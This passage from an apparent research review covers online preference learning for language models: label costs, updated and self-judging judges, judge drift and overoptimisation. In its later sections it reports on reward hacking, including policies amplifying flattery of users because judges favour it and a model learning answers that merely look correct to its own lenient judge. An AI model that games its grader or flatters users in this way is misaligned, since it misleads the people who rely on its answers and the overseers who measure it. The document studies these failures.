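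Part of the online gain may also come from differences other than fresh labels. The offline policy trains on two random answers per prompt, while the online policy trains partly on the best and worst of 16. A fixed judge could also pick extreme pairs without new human labels, as the one in Swamy and colleagues' experiments did. The offline method also lacks the constant $\epsilon$. With extreme pairs and this constant, it might have needed far fewer than 200,000 choices.

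In an earlier paper from the same group, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) updated only the reward model and found that choosing pairs by uncertainty let them reach high performance with far fewer queries.

The main evidence against actively choosing which pairs to label comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which found no consistent gain over random sampling. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's answers are so informative that a random sample of them works well. But they chose pairs using the policy's probabilities, which may not reflect a judge's uncertainty about people's preferences.

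### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match offline training on a billion choices after only a million, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices:

$$w(n) = 1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of choices at which the policy draws level with the starting policy, and $b$ sets how quickly it improves after that. Setting the two curves equal shows how many offline choices match a given number of online ones:

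$$n_{\text{offline}} \propto n_{\text{online}}^{\,b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}}.$$

The two headline comparisons, 20,000 online labels against 200,000 offline and a million against a billion, imply that the number of labels offline training needs grows as the number online training needs raised to a power of about 2.2. Offline labels would then grow roughly as the square of online labels, so the saving would keep growing with the amount of data.

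Small errors in the exponent make a large difference when the curves are extended this far. If the exponent were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so the projection extends the online curve at least fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold. It also assumes that both methods would keep approaching a perfect win rate at the same pace. The tenfold figure is much better supported than this projection. The Weekly Salt's reviewer considers the saving within the simulator solid, but thinks the same scaling might not hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

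### What a human label costs

The price of a label depends mostly on how long it takes and who provides it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people 8.3 cents per label to check TikTok comments for hate speech, which is about 25 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £9 an hour. A label from GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents.

Quality control can more than double the price of human labeling. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether uses of the word "they" were singular or plural, for about 41 cents per example. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so each usable example cost 93 cents.

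Expert labels cost far more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 scores. The paper values their time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment. This is an estimate based on a rate of $1,000 an hour, and some of the lawyers worked pro bono.

Comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers probably cost something in between. Banerjee and colleagues' figure was $1.30 per example, while AfterQuery cites estimates of several dollars for a high-quality comparison. AfterQuery sells training data, so it has an interest in the matter, but careful reading of two long answers could well cost that much.

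### A budget for one run

*AERO*, the method from Singhal, Huang and Fayek that sends a prompt to the labeller when its judges disagree, has published figures for both labels and computing. Its paper compares the method with online DPO, which has no judge and sends every pair to the labeller. These are the final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, with a reward model as the labeller during training:

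| Policy | Online DPO: gold labels | Online DPO: win rate | *AERO*: gold labels | *AERO*: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 64,000 | 8.8% | 27,300 | 11.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 64,000 | 12.9% | 31,500 | 15.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 38,400 | 40.5% | 18,300 | 44.4% |

*AERO* used less than half as many gold labels and had the higher win rate each time. The evidence is weaker for the largest model, because its results come from single runs and the methods didn't clearly differ from each other or from the untrained policy on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard.

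The judge's labels probably explain only part of the advantage. When the researchers had the labeller check 6,381 of them, 76.4% matched its choice. By the arithmetic in the previous section, each of the judge's labels is worth about 0.28 correct ones. The 33,200 in a run of the smallest model are therefore worth about 9,300. Adding these to the labeller's own labels brings the total to 36,600, far below online DPO's 64,000. Much of the rest of the advantage presumably comes from choosing more useful pairs.

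Generating 20 answers to each prompt instead of two takes more compute. A run of the smallest model took about 53 GPU-hours and 27 hours from start to finish, compared with 22 GPU-hours and 11 hours for online DPO. The judge has 20 scoring heads, but they share one network, so it processes each answer only once.

The next table gives the total cost of one such run at different label prices, assuming that a GPU-hour costs $2:

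| Price per gold label | Where the price comes from | Online DPO | *AERO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | GPT-5.2 on short comments | $109 | $134 |
| 8.3 cents | People on short comments | $5,400 | $2,400 |
| $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues' human-labelled examples | $83,200 | $35,600 |
| $16 | Lawyers on legal work | $1.02 million | $437,000 |

*AERO* costs about $62 more in computing and saves 36,700 labels, so it saves money if a label costs more than about 0.17 cents. Any realistic price for a human label is far higher. But if a cheap model supplies the gold labels, there is little reason to limit the number of them. The *D2PO* run with GPT-4 labels, for example, used up to 54 GPU-hours, or $108 at the same rate, while its 500 labels cost $60.

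For much larger policies, computing could become the main cost. At $1.30 a label, *AERO* saves $47,700 on labels, about 770 times its extra computing cost. If computing cost grows in proportion to model size, the extra cost would equal the savings at around 770 billion parameters, or at around 77 billion if the answers were ten times as long, as they can be when a model writes out its reasoning first. These rough estimates suggest that sampling 20 answers per prompt is a much better bargain for a small chat model than for a large reasoning model.

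The full method from Asghari and colleagues samples more answers per label than offline training, but possibly fewer overall. It samples 32 answers for every gold label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline training samples two answers per label and, if it uses batches of the same size throughout, another two per label when the policy trains, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels. The paper doesn't report GPU-hours, but saving labels may have required little extra computing in this case. The loop still has to hold a 9-billion-parameter judge in memory alongside the policy and its reference, an averaged copy of the policy's past weights.

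### Waiting for people

A simulated labeller answers almost at once, while human annotators in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* needed one to two hours per 100 examples, or 36 to 72 seconds each. Comparing two long answers would usually take longer.

The delay matters most when the judge updates often. *D2PO*'s Word Collector run has 2,000 rounds with two gold labels each. Runs of that size took about 2.5 hours, or 4.5 seconds per round. With two people working in parallel at the speed above, labelling would add 20 to 40 hours.

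The GPT-4 run on UltraFeedback has only five rounds of 100 labels each. Ten people could label each round in 6 to 12 minutes, which would add at most an hour to the 18-hour run. Smaller and larger rounds gave similar results on that task, so large rounds are the better choice with human labellers.

The cycle from Asghari and colleagues needs about 313 successive batches of 64 choices to collect 20,000 labels. With 64 people on call, waiting for their answers would add only three to six hours in total, but few projects can keep 64 people ready to answer whenever the model finishes a batch.

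Developers often buy labels through a vendor. Lambert describes a typical small contract of about $500,000 that delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers have to book weeks ahead for work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding, and can't always postpone it if the model isn't ready. They also tend to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. That is awkward for an updated judge, because the earliest labels influence everything it labels afterwards.

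With weekly deliveries, the judge could be updated about six times. The closest match in the Google DeepMind experiments is periodic training, which retrains the judge and the policy after every 25,600 choices. It beat offline training but fell short of the full method. The full method needed only 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. At 20,000 choices, periodic training hasn't had its first update, so it is still identical to offline training. A developer who buys 20,000 labels in six deliveries would therefore need to retrain after every 3,000 or so, a schedule that the paper didn't test.

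Companies with a popular chatbot can avoid the vendor by showing users two answers and asking which is better. This could provide a steady supply of labels on the current policy's answers, at little cost per label. But users have no instructions and little reason to read carefully, and the company may not learn much from their choices. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT in which the two answers were nearly the same.

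## Should the policy be its own judge?

A language model that can write answers can also compare them, so the policy could do the judge's job too. Each training step would then change both the judge and the policy, and a wrong label could make both worse. In experiments so far, a separate judge has worked better when the labels are unreliable, as they usually are when human labels are scarce. A stronger model can often label its own answers for a few rounds without harm if it already judges the task well.

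### What self-judging offers

The simplest saving from using the policy as its own judge is memory. DPO already keeps two copies of the model in memory, the policy and the frozen reference, and a separate judge of the same size would add a third model. With 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the judge's weights take up 14 gigabytes.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to be both the policy and the judge. Their method, SELF-JUDGE, fine-tunes the model on a mix of two kinds of examples. In some, the model is given a prompt and learns to write the answer that people preferred. In others, it is also given two answers, A and B, and learns to output the letter of the better one. The model then writes new pairs of answers, judges each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the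 first position, and trains on the results with DPO.

Learning to write also made the model a slightly better judge. Its accuracy in predicting held-out human choices about helpfulness was 66.5% after training on judging alone and 68.3% after training on both tasks. A 13-billion-parameter version improved more, from 66.9% to 72.1%. The finished model can also choose which of its own answers to give a user. One version, trained on UltraFeedback, wrote 16 answers to each prompt and kept the winner of a knockout tournament, which raised its win rate on an early version of AlpacaEval from 80.0% to 88.4%.

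By default, SELF-JUDGE uses the frozen reference copy of the policy as a fixed judge. This takes no extra memory because DPO needs that copy anyway. When Lee and colleagues used the current policy as the judge instead, the win rate was 42.4%, compared with 44.9% for the frozen copy. With 805 test prompts, that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that updating the judge helped.

The method also needs human labels to begin with, 43,835 pairs in this case. Other self-judging methods need far fewer, though the money saved can be small. At $1.30 a label, the 500 gold labels in the UltraFeedback run of *D2PO* would cost $650.

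### A policy that grades its own answers

Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve along with the policy. They started from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers. They also trained it on 1,630 example gradings, which a model had written and which they kept only if the scores agreed with how people had ranked the answers. Each round then has four steps:

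1. A fixed model writes new prompts, and the policy writes four answers to each.
2. The policy grades each answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the loop averages the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO. The new version does both the writing and the grading in the next round.

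Over two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the grader. The policy's own grades agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%, although it had seen no new examples of grading. This increase in agreement makes each label worth about 22% more, by the formula from the section on label errors. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following grading instructions.

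Training on the 1,630 human gradings had raised the same judge's accuracy by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%, compared with 3 points from self-judging. Some of those 3 points could be chance, because the test set had only 541 graded answers. The judge was also very sensitive to the wording of its grading prompt. With a different wording, the model that scored 65.1% agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs.

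The win rates probably overstate the gain, because the policy's answers more than doubled in length and model graders tend to favour longer answers. However, in a small check on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and their choices showed the same overall trend as GPT-4's.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds explicit training for the judge. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one 11 times. The loop picks the answer whose grades vary most. The model then compares that answer's gradings with one another, and DPO trains it to grade more like the best and less like the worst. After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the same loop without judge training.

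It's less clear that the judge itself improved. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last. In another test, each model picked the best and worst of seven of its own answers, and GPT-4 said whether it agreed. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the trained judge 64.5% of the time and with the judge from the simpler loop 64.4% of the time. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled first, the trained judge matched GPT-4's labels more often, 57.4% to 53.0%, but the sampling error is nearly 4 points.

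Meanwhile, the judge became more biased. When the model compared two gradings of the same answer, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. This rewarded generous grading, and the average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which makes good answers hard to tell from better ones. The model also increasingly preferred whichever grading came first. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round and continued training only the policy.

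But self-judging did better than an outside judge in one comparison. The win rate was 27.9% with self-judging and 24.6% when Starling, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, chose the pairs in the first round. The researchers suspect that Starling was biased towards long answers.

### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives mathematical guarantees for repeated self-judging, but only for the version that scores answers by log-probability, $r(x,y)=\log\pi(y|x)$. The winner is then whichever answer the policy was more likely to write. With this score, the formula for the best policy from the first section becomes

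$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi(y|x)\,e^{\log\pi(y|x)/\beta}\;=\;\pi(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The first rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is better, so even if people prefer the second, its probability falls from 40% to 4% in three rounds.

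The main theorem is accordingly about the policy's confidence in its own favourite answer, meaning the one it gives the highest probability. Suppose the policy trains for $T$ rounds on $n$ pairs each. The share of prompts on which its favourite ends up with a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is then at most roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}}\;+\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}},$$

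leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by the favourite's starting probability, so it is large for a policy that starts out undecided. The number $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up.

A poor start affects only the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. By contrast, the paper proves that, on some problems, any one-round method leaves the policy undecided on a share of prompts that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. Repeated rounds can therefore make an undecided policy consistent when one round would fail.

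The theorem assumes that the policy's network can represent the best policy, and that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout training. Its bound is also of little use for long answers. If the favourite has 200 tokens with a probability of 90% each, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Since $c$ can't be larger than that, the bound is uninformative until each round has over a billion pairs. It's more useful for short answers, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test.

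The paper acknowledges that the early rounds make the policy consistent with its own confident answers and don't aim to fit an outside preference. This helps when the most likely answer is usually right, as it may be in arithmetic. The paper cites work in which such scores beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. There is much less reason to expect the most likely reply to a professor's email to be the most tactful one. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that grades its answers against written criteria, as in Yuan and colleagues' method.

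### How a wrong label reaches the judge

When the policy judges itself, a wrong label also changes the scores that decide later labels. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, describe this in terms of gradients. Suppose a training step changes the shared weights $\theta$ by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient from the policy's labels and $\eta$ is the step size. If $L_J$ is a loss that measures the judge's errors, then for a small step

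$$L_J(\theta-\eta g)\;\approx\;L_J(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_J(\theta),\,g\rangle.$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the inner product is positive and a training step on the policy also improves the judge, which is the benefit Yuan and colleagues hoped for. If enough labels are wrong, the inner product can become negative. The step then makes the judge worse, so it produces more wrong labels. The argument covers only one step, so it doesn't prove that errors must build up over many rounds.

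Singhal and colleagues tested this by running the *D2PO* loop with three kinds of judge, each given the same number of gold labels. The first was the usual explicit reward model. The second was a separate model with implicit scores, trained only on gold labels. The third was the policy itself, also with implicit scores.

The self-judge failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and did poorly on Word Collector, but it was the best of the three on Contrastive Distillation. The separate judge with implicit scores did about as well as the reward model, so the type of score doesn't explain the failures. The main remaining difference is that the self-judge also trained on its own labels, 16 for every gold label on the three tasks where it did badly. Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that these noisy labels contaminated the judge.

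Contrastive Distillation had even more judge-made labels, 32 per gold label, so its result needs another explanation. The most likely one is that its scoring rule closely resembles an implicit score, since both are based on a difference between two log-probabilities. The rule compares a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a 125-million-parameter one, and the implicit score compares the policy, which starts from that same smaller model, with its reference. If the policy came to match the larger model, its implicit scores would rank answers almost perfectly, so on this task, training the policy to write better answers is nearly the same as training it to judge them better. Even so, training failed when gold labels made up a smaller share of the data.

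The self-judges in this test had at most 1.3 billion parameters and used their own likelihoods as scores. The results are therefore weak evidence about a much larger model that grades answers with a detailed prompt.

### The frozen-judge experiment

Zhu and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with a larger policy, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They used questions from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The policy wrote five answers to each question and marked each answer safe or unsafe. If a question had harmful intent, only a direct refusal counted as safe. They then trained the policy with DPO on pairs in which an answer marked safe was preferred to one marked unsafe.

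The researchers use GPT-5 in place of people to rate the policy's answers. They use these ratings to measure answer quality and compare them with the policy's verdicts on its own answers. Before training, answer quality was 89.9%, and the policy's verdicts matched GPT-5's on 84.8% of the answers.

The researchers then lowered this agreement in the first round only, by flipping some of the policy's correct verdicts. They trained two versions of the policy in that round on the same prompts, answers and labels, so both were essentially identical after the first update. From the second round on, one version judged its own answers with its current weights, while the other used a frozen copy of the starting weights as its judge. Both kept training on their own new answers.

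These are the changes in answer quality between the end of the first round and the end of the third, in percentage points:

| Correct verdicts flipped in round one | Agreement with GPT-5 after flipping | Self-judging | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

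At 72.1% agreement, the first update lowered answer quality by only about half a point, which fits the earlier finding that a policy can tolerate many random errors. Most of the damage came later, and the self-judging policy finished at 76.6%, compared with about 89.3% for the one with the frozen judge. Nobody flipped any labels after the first round, so the gap came from letting the judge change. Self-judging lost less at 67.8% agreement than at 72.1%, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

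When the researchers instead corrected some of the wrong verdicts, the answer quality from self-judging rose from 92.2% to as much as 95.6%.

The agreement rates aren't comparable with the accuracies on pairs in earlier sections. About 90% of the policy's answers were safe before training, so a judge that labeled every answer safe would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the policy did. That judge would still have been useless, because it would never have found a losing answer. For the same reason, agreement may have risen after training partly because the policy became safer and the judge more lenient.

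The frozen judge also differs from the judge in *D2PO*, which learns from gold labels before and during the loop. The experiment shows that keeping the judge's weights out of the policy's training can prevent a decline, but it doesn't measure the benefit of adding new human labels.

### When self-judging works

Without flipped labels, self-judging did slightly better than freezing the judge. After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model had an answer quality of 92.2% when it judged itself and 91.5% when a frozen copy judged it. Two Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, also improved by judging themselves. The smaller one's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, rose from 62.4% to 69.6%. This supports Yuan and colleagues' view that a policy and its judge can improve together.

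But a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model fell from 88.6% to 45.4% on the safety task, even with no flipped labels. At the start, its verdicts matched GPT-5's on only 71.8% of answers. When the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong verdicts, which brought agreement to about 80%, the model improved for a round or two and then levelled off. For both Llama models, the threshold between improvement and decline was roughly 75% to 80% agreement. Zhu and colleagues caution that this range depends on the model and the task.

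A developer can estimate how well a model agrees with human labels from a few hundred labelled answers. For the trained 8-billion-parameter model, estimates from 256 labelled answers varied by about 1 percentage point around the true agreement, and estimates from 32 varied by about 3 points. Each estimate applies only to the current policy, so the developer needs to repeat the check as training goes on. The developer could also use the labels collected for these checks to train a separate judge.

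Training a model on its own output usually doesn't cause runaway change by itself. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a cynical view of people, then trained each new version on text from the previous one. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. When the models trained on documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. In both settings, models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, including one that wrote little except lucky emojis.

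The result was different with DPO, where each cycle treated answers from the latest version as winners and answers from the original model as losers. The traits reliably grew when training continued from the latest weights, in some runs to an extreme, but the growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original weights. One exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

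These experiments used no judge, because the latest version's answer was always labeled the winner. But a self-judge that prefers its own current habits would produce similar labels. Yuan and colleagues' loop and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* both carry the weights over from one round to the next. Restarting from the original weights looks like an easy precaution, although Roe and colleagues didn't test whether it would keep a self-judge accurate.

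### Repairs that keep one model

CREAM, a 2025 method from Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues, compares how successive versions of the policy rank the same answers. The less the rankings agree, the more weight the loss gives to the opposite label. cDPO also gives weight to the opposite label, but it uses a fixed error rate. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, CREAM raised the 3-billion-parameter model's final answer quality on the safety task from 45.4% to 56.4%, still far below its starting level. Two versions of one model are likely to share mistakes, and CREAM treats the labels they agree on as reliable even when both versions are wrong.

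Another 2025 method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes the winning and losing answers from different stages of training. This alone may not prevent a drift towards the policy's own habits. In the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues, the winning and losing answers also came from different stages, and the traits still grew.

Zhu and colleagues propose limiting how much the policy's training can change the judge. Their method uses 16 question–answer pairs to find the directions of weight change that would affect the model's verdicts on those pairs, then halves each update's movement in those directions. This adds about 2.4% to the training time. The 3-billion-parameter model's final answer quality was 84.4% with the method and 45.4% without it, but it would have been higher still with no self-training. The three stronger models ended 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with the method than without it.

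The researchers also checked what the method removed in the third round of ordinary training on the 8-billion-parameter model. About 45% of it would have made the judge more accurate, 40% would have made the judge less accurate, and the effect of the rest was unclear. So for a model that judges well, sharing weights seems to help the judge about as often as it hurts.

For questions with a definite answer, a simpler fix is to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one being judged. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against its own judgments, which rewarded answers that merely looked right. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers, although the model could solve about 93% of the problems itself. When it had to write its own answer first, it accepted only 1% of wrong answers and still accepted 97% of correct ones.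 This method depends on the model being able to solve the problem, and it can't be used to decide which of two polite emails is more tactful.

All these repairs keep the policy and the judge in one model. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a separate reward model that keeps updating without human labels, and credits those updates for gains that continued through ten rounds.

### Does a separate judge still share the policy's taste?

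Separate weights keep the policy's training from changing the judge, but the judge may still share the policy's preferences. In many of these experiments, both started from the same pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues list self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text, among the known biases of model judges.

Part of this bias cancels out during training. Both answers in a pair come from the policy, so a bonus for the policy's general style raises both scores equally. But the judge can still favour the more typical of the two answers. Suppose it adds 0.3 to any answer that opens by restating the question, a habit it shares with the policy. An answer with that opening and a true score of 0.4 will then get 0.7 and beat one without it whose true score is 0.6.

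DPO makes the opening more common until nearly every answer has it. Both answers in a pair then usually get the bonus, so it cancels out again, but the policy keeps using the opening. A bias towards length has no such limit, because one answer in a pair is almost always longer. Self-judging by log-probability is the extreme case, since the score measures only how typical an answer is.

There is only indirect evidence on how much this matters for a separate judge. The frozen judge in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was an exact copy of the starting policy, and answer quality held up well unless most labels were wrong. Starting from the same model is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. But GPT-5 checked whether the answers were safe, and such a test could easily miss a gradual change in style.

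The judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* showed only limited improvement on answers written by other models or people, as one would expect if it had adapted to a single style. Human labels should correct some of the preferences that a separate judge shares with the policy, but only if the answers in the labelled pairs differ in the traits those preferences concern. If both answers in every pair restate the question, the judge can't learn from the labels whether people like that.

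A judge from another model family may avoid some of these shared preferences, but it will have its own biases, such as Starling's apparent length bias. To test directly for a bias towards the policy, people and the judge could both compare the policy's answers with another model's answers of similar length. If the judge picks the policy's answer clearly more often than people do, it probably favours the policy's style. This bias does the most damage in a final evaluation against other models, where only the policy's answers benefit from it, so a judge from the policy's own family is a poor choice there.

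## Why does the judge lose accuracy as the policy changes?

Training the policy doesn't change the judge's separate weights, but it does change the answers the judge has to score. Suppose the first policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and people like answers of about 200 words best. In every labelled pair the longer answer is better, so the judge learns to favour length and ranks all the pairs correctly. The policy trains on the judge's labels, and its answers grow. Once they all pass 200 words, the longer answer in each pair is worse, but the judge still prefers it. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, and every new label pushes the policy towards even longer answers.

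This loss of accuracy is called drift. Gao and colleagues use a similar example, and mention seeing trained policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones.

### Unfamiliar answers, close pairs and favoured errors

In the length example, the judge fails because its training pairs contained no long answers, so it has to extrapolate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual course of training. High scores correlate with real quality early on, but strong optimisation then moves the policy towards answers that were rare in the judge's training data.

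Accuracy can also fall because the two answers in a pair become more alike. Suppose the true gaps in quality follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the judge's errors in estimating them follow another with standard deviation $n$. The judge then picks the better answer with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{s}{n}.$$

The judge ranks 75% of pairs correctly when the true quality gaps are spread as widely as its errors, 65% when they are half as wide, and 58% when they are a quarter as wide. As the gaps narrow, the pairs become harder to rank, even though the judge estimates quality as well as before.

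Policies do converge in this way. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used DPO and fixed judges to train policies to write stories. At the peak of one run, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line. On tasks with a right answer, pairs can end up providing no information at all. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the policy wrote eight answers to each question, and 57% of these groups of eight were all right or all wrong.

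The remaining cause is that training makes the answers the judge overrates more common. Wang and colleagues give the example of flattery. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the judge learns this preference, and training the policy then amplifies it. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 flatters the user, and the judge always wrongly prefers it to one that doesn't. At first this affects only 0.2% of pairs, so a test of the judge would probably miss it. But training on those pairs makes flattery more common. By the time 30% of answers flatter the user, 42% of pairs contain exactly one flattering answer, and the judge gets all of them wrong.

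If every answer eventually flatters the user, the judge's error of favoring flattery no longer affects its choice in any pair. Its measured accuracy then recovers, although the answers are now at their worst. Accuracy on the policy's current pairs is therefore an incomplete check without a measure of whether the answers are improving.

### Why more labels on the old answers don't remove the error

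*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that buying more labels may not improve an inaccurate judge if the labels are all on the first policy's answers.

Write $L_{\pi}(\theta)$ for the average loss of a judge with weights $\theta$ on pairs from policy $\pi$. With unlimited labels on answers from the first policy $\pi_1$, training finds the weights $\theta^{\circ}$ that minimise $L_{\pi_1}$. But at step $i$ the judge has to rank answers from $\pi_i$, and the best weights for those are the $\theta^{*}$ that minimise $L_{\pi_i}$. By definition,

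$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^{\circ})\;\ge\;L_{\pi_i}(\theta^{*}).$$

The two sides are equal at the start, when $\pi_i$ and $\pi_1$ are the same policy, but they generally differ after that. More labels on the old answers bring the judge closer to $\theta^{\circ}$, which is the wrong target. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it doesn't converge to the right value however much data it gets. Since the policy is trained on the judge's labels, it may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and steps.

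The argument assumes that no setting of the judge's weights reproduces human preferences exactly. In the length example, the judge in effect fits a straight line to a curve. The best-fitting line slopes up for answers of 50 to 150 words and down for answers of 250 to 350 words. No single line fits both ranges, and more labels on short answers would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

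A judge that could represent the curve would do better. If quality followed a parabola with its peak at 200 words, the judge could learn the curve from enough labels on short answers, because people's preference for the longer answer weakens as lengths approach 200. It would then rank long answers correctly without any labels on them.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that real human preferences generally lie outside what a judge can represent. That seems reasonable, but the inequality doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be small for a large judge and a policy that has changed little. A judge trained on few labels also makes errors from lack of data, which more labels on old answers can reduce.

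In a toy task that illustrates the problem, the policy picks points on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The judge, a network with only four hidden units, was accurate around the policy's starting position. As the policy moved away, the judge's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. The experiment shows how the failure happens, but with such a small judge it doesn't show how often this happens with language models.

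### How accurate the judges in *D2PO* stayed

To measure drift directly, Singhal and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from the current policy at intervals during training and checked how often the judge and the gold labeller chose the same one, excluding ties.

The first test used a fixed judge trained on 50,000 labels. Its accuracy generally fell as the policy trained, most clearly on Word Collector and Math Expressions, and at some points it was about 50%, no better than guessing. Labels that inaccurate can't guide training, which fits the low score of the policy trained with this judge on Word Collector.

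The updated judge stayed above chance during training and became more accurate on some tasks. It used at most 5,600 labels, compared with 50,000. It was often more accurate than the policy's implicit scores, so it could still correct the policy.

The policy's answers change more than usual on these tasks. On Unique Nouns, the judge starts with pairs of ordinary chat answers from UltraFeedback, but later has to rank answers such as one that begins "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video Police Team". It's not surprising that the judge needs new labels for answers like these.

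On the more realistic chat task, which used a 7-billion-parameter policy and the Eurus reward model as the labeller, the updated judge was more accurate than the starting judge from early in training, but by a smaller margin than on the synthetic tasks. The chat answers may have changed less, leaving less drift to correct. Or 3,000 labels may not have been enough to learn the preferences of a large reward model.

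The measurements can't show how much each cause contributed. Leaving out ties doesn't remove near-ties, so the fixed judge's accuracy may have fallen partly because the pairs became closer in quality. This is unlikely to explain the whole decline, though, because the updated judge could improve while its own policy was changing. The judge with 50,000 labels ranked answers from a different policy than the updated judge did, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable.

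A fixed judge doesn't always lose accuracy as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on questions with an answer key that was hidden from the judge. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. The answers grew longer, but the extra length didn't raise their scores. A hundred steps is a short run, and correctness probably depends less on style than helpfulness does. Still, the result is a reason to measure any loss of accuracy before trying to correct it.

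### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues (2022) found a formula for overoptimisation, which happens when the judge's score keeps rising while quality measured by the true standard stalls or falls. They used the 6-billion-parameter labeller and smaller judges described in the first section, and most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters.

They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy:

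$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y|x)}\right].$$

This is the average, over the policy's own answers, of how much their log-probability has risen. The unit is the nat. At 10 nats, a typical answer is about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score gained through reinforcement learning was close to

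$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

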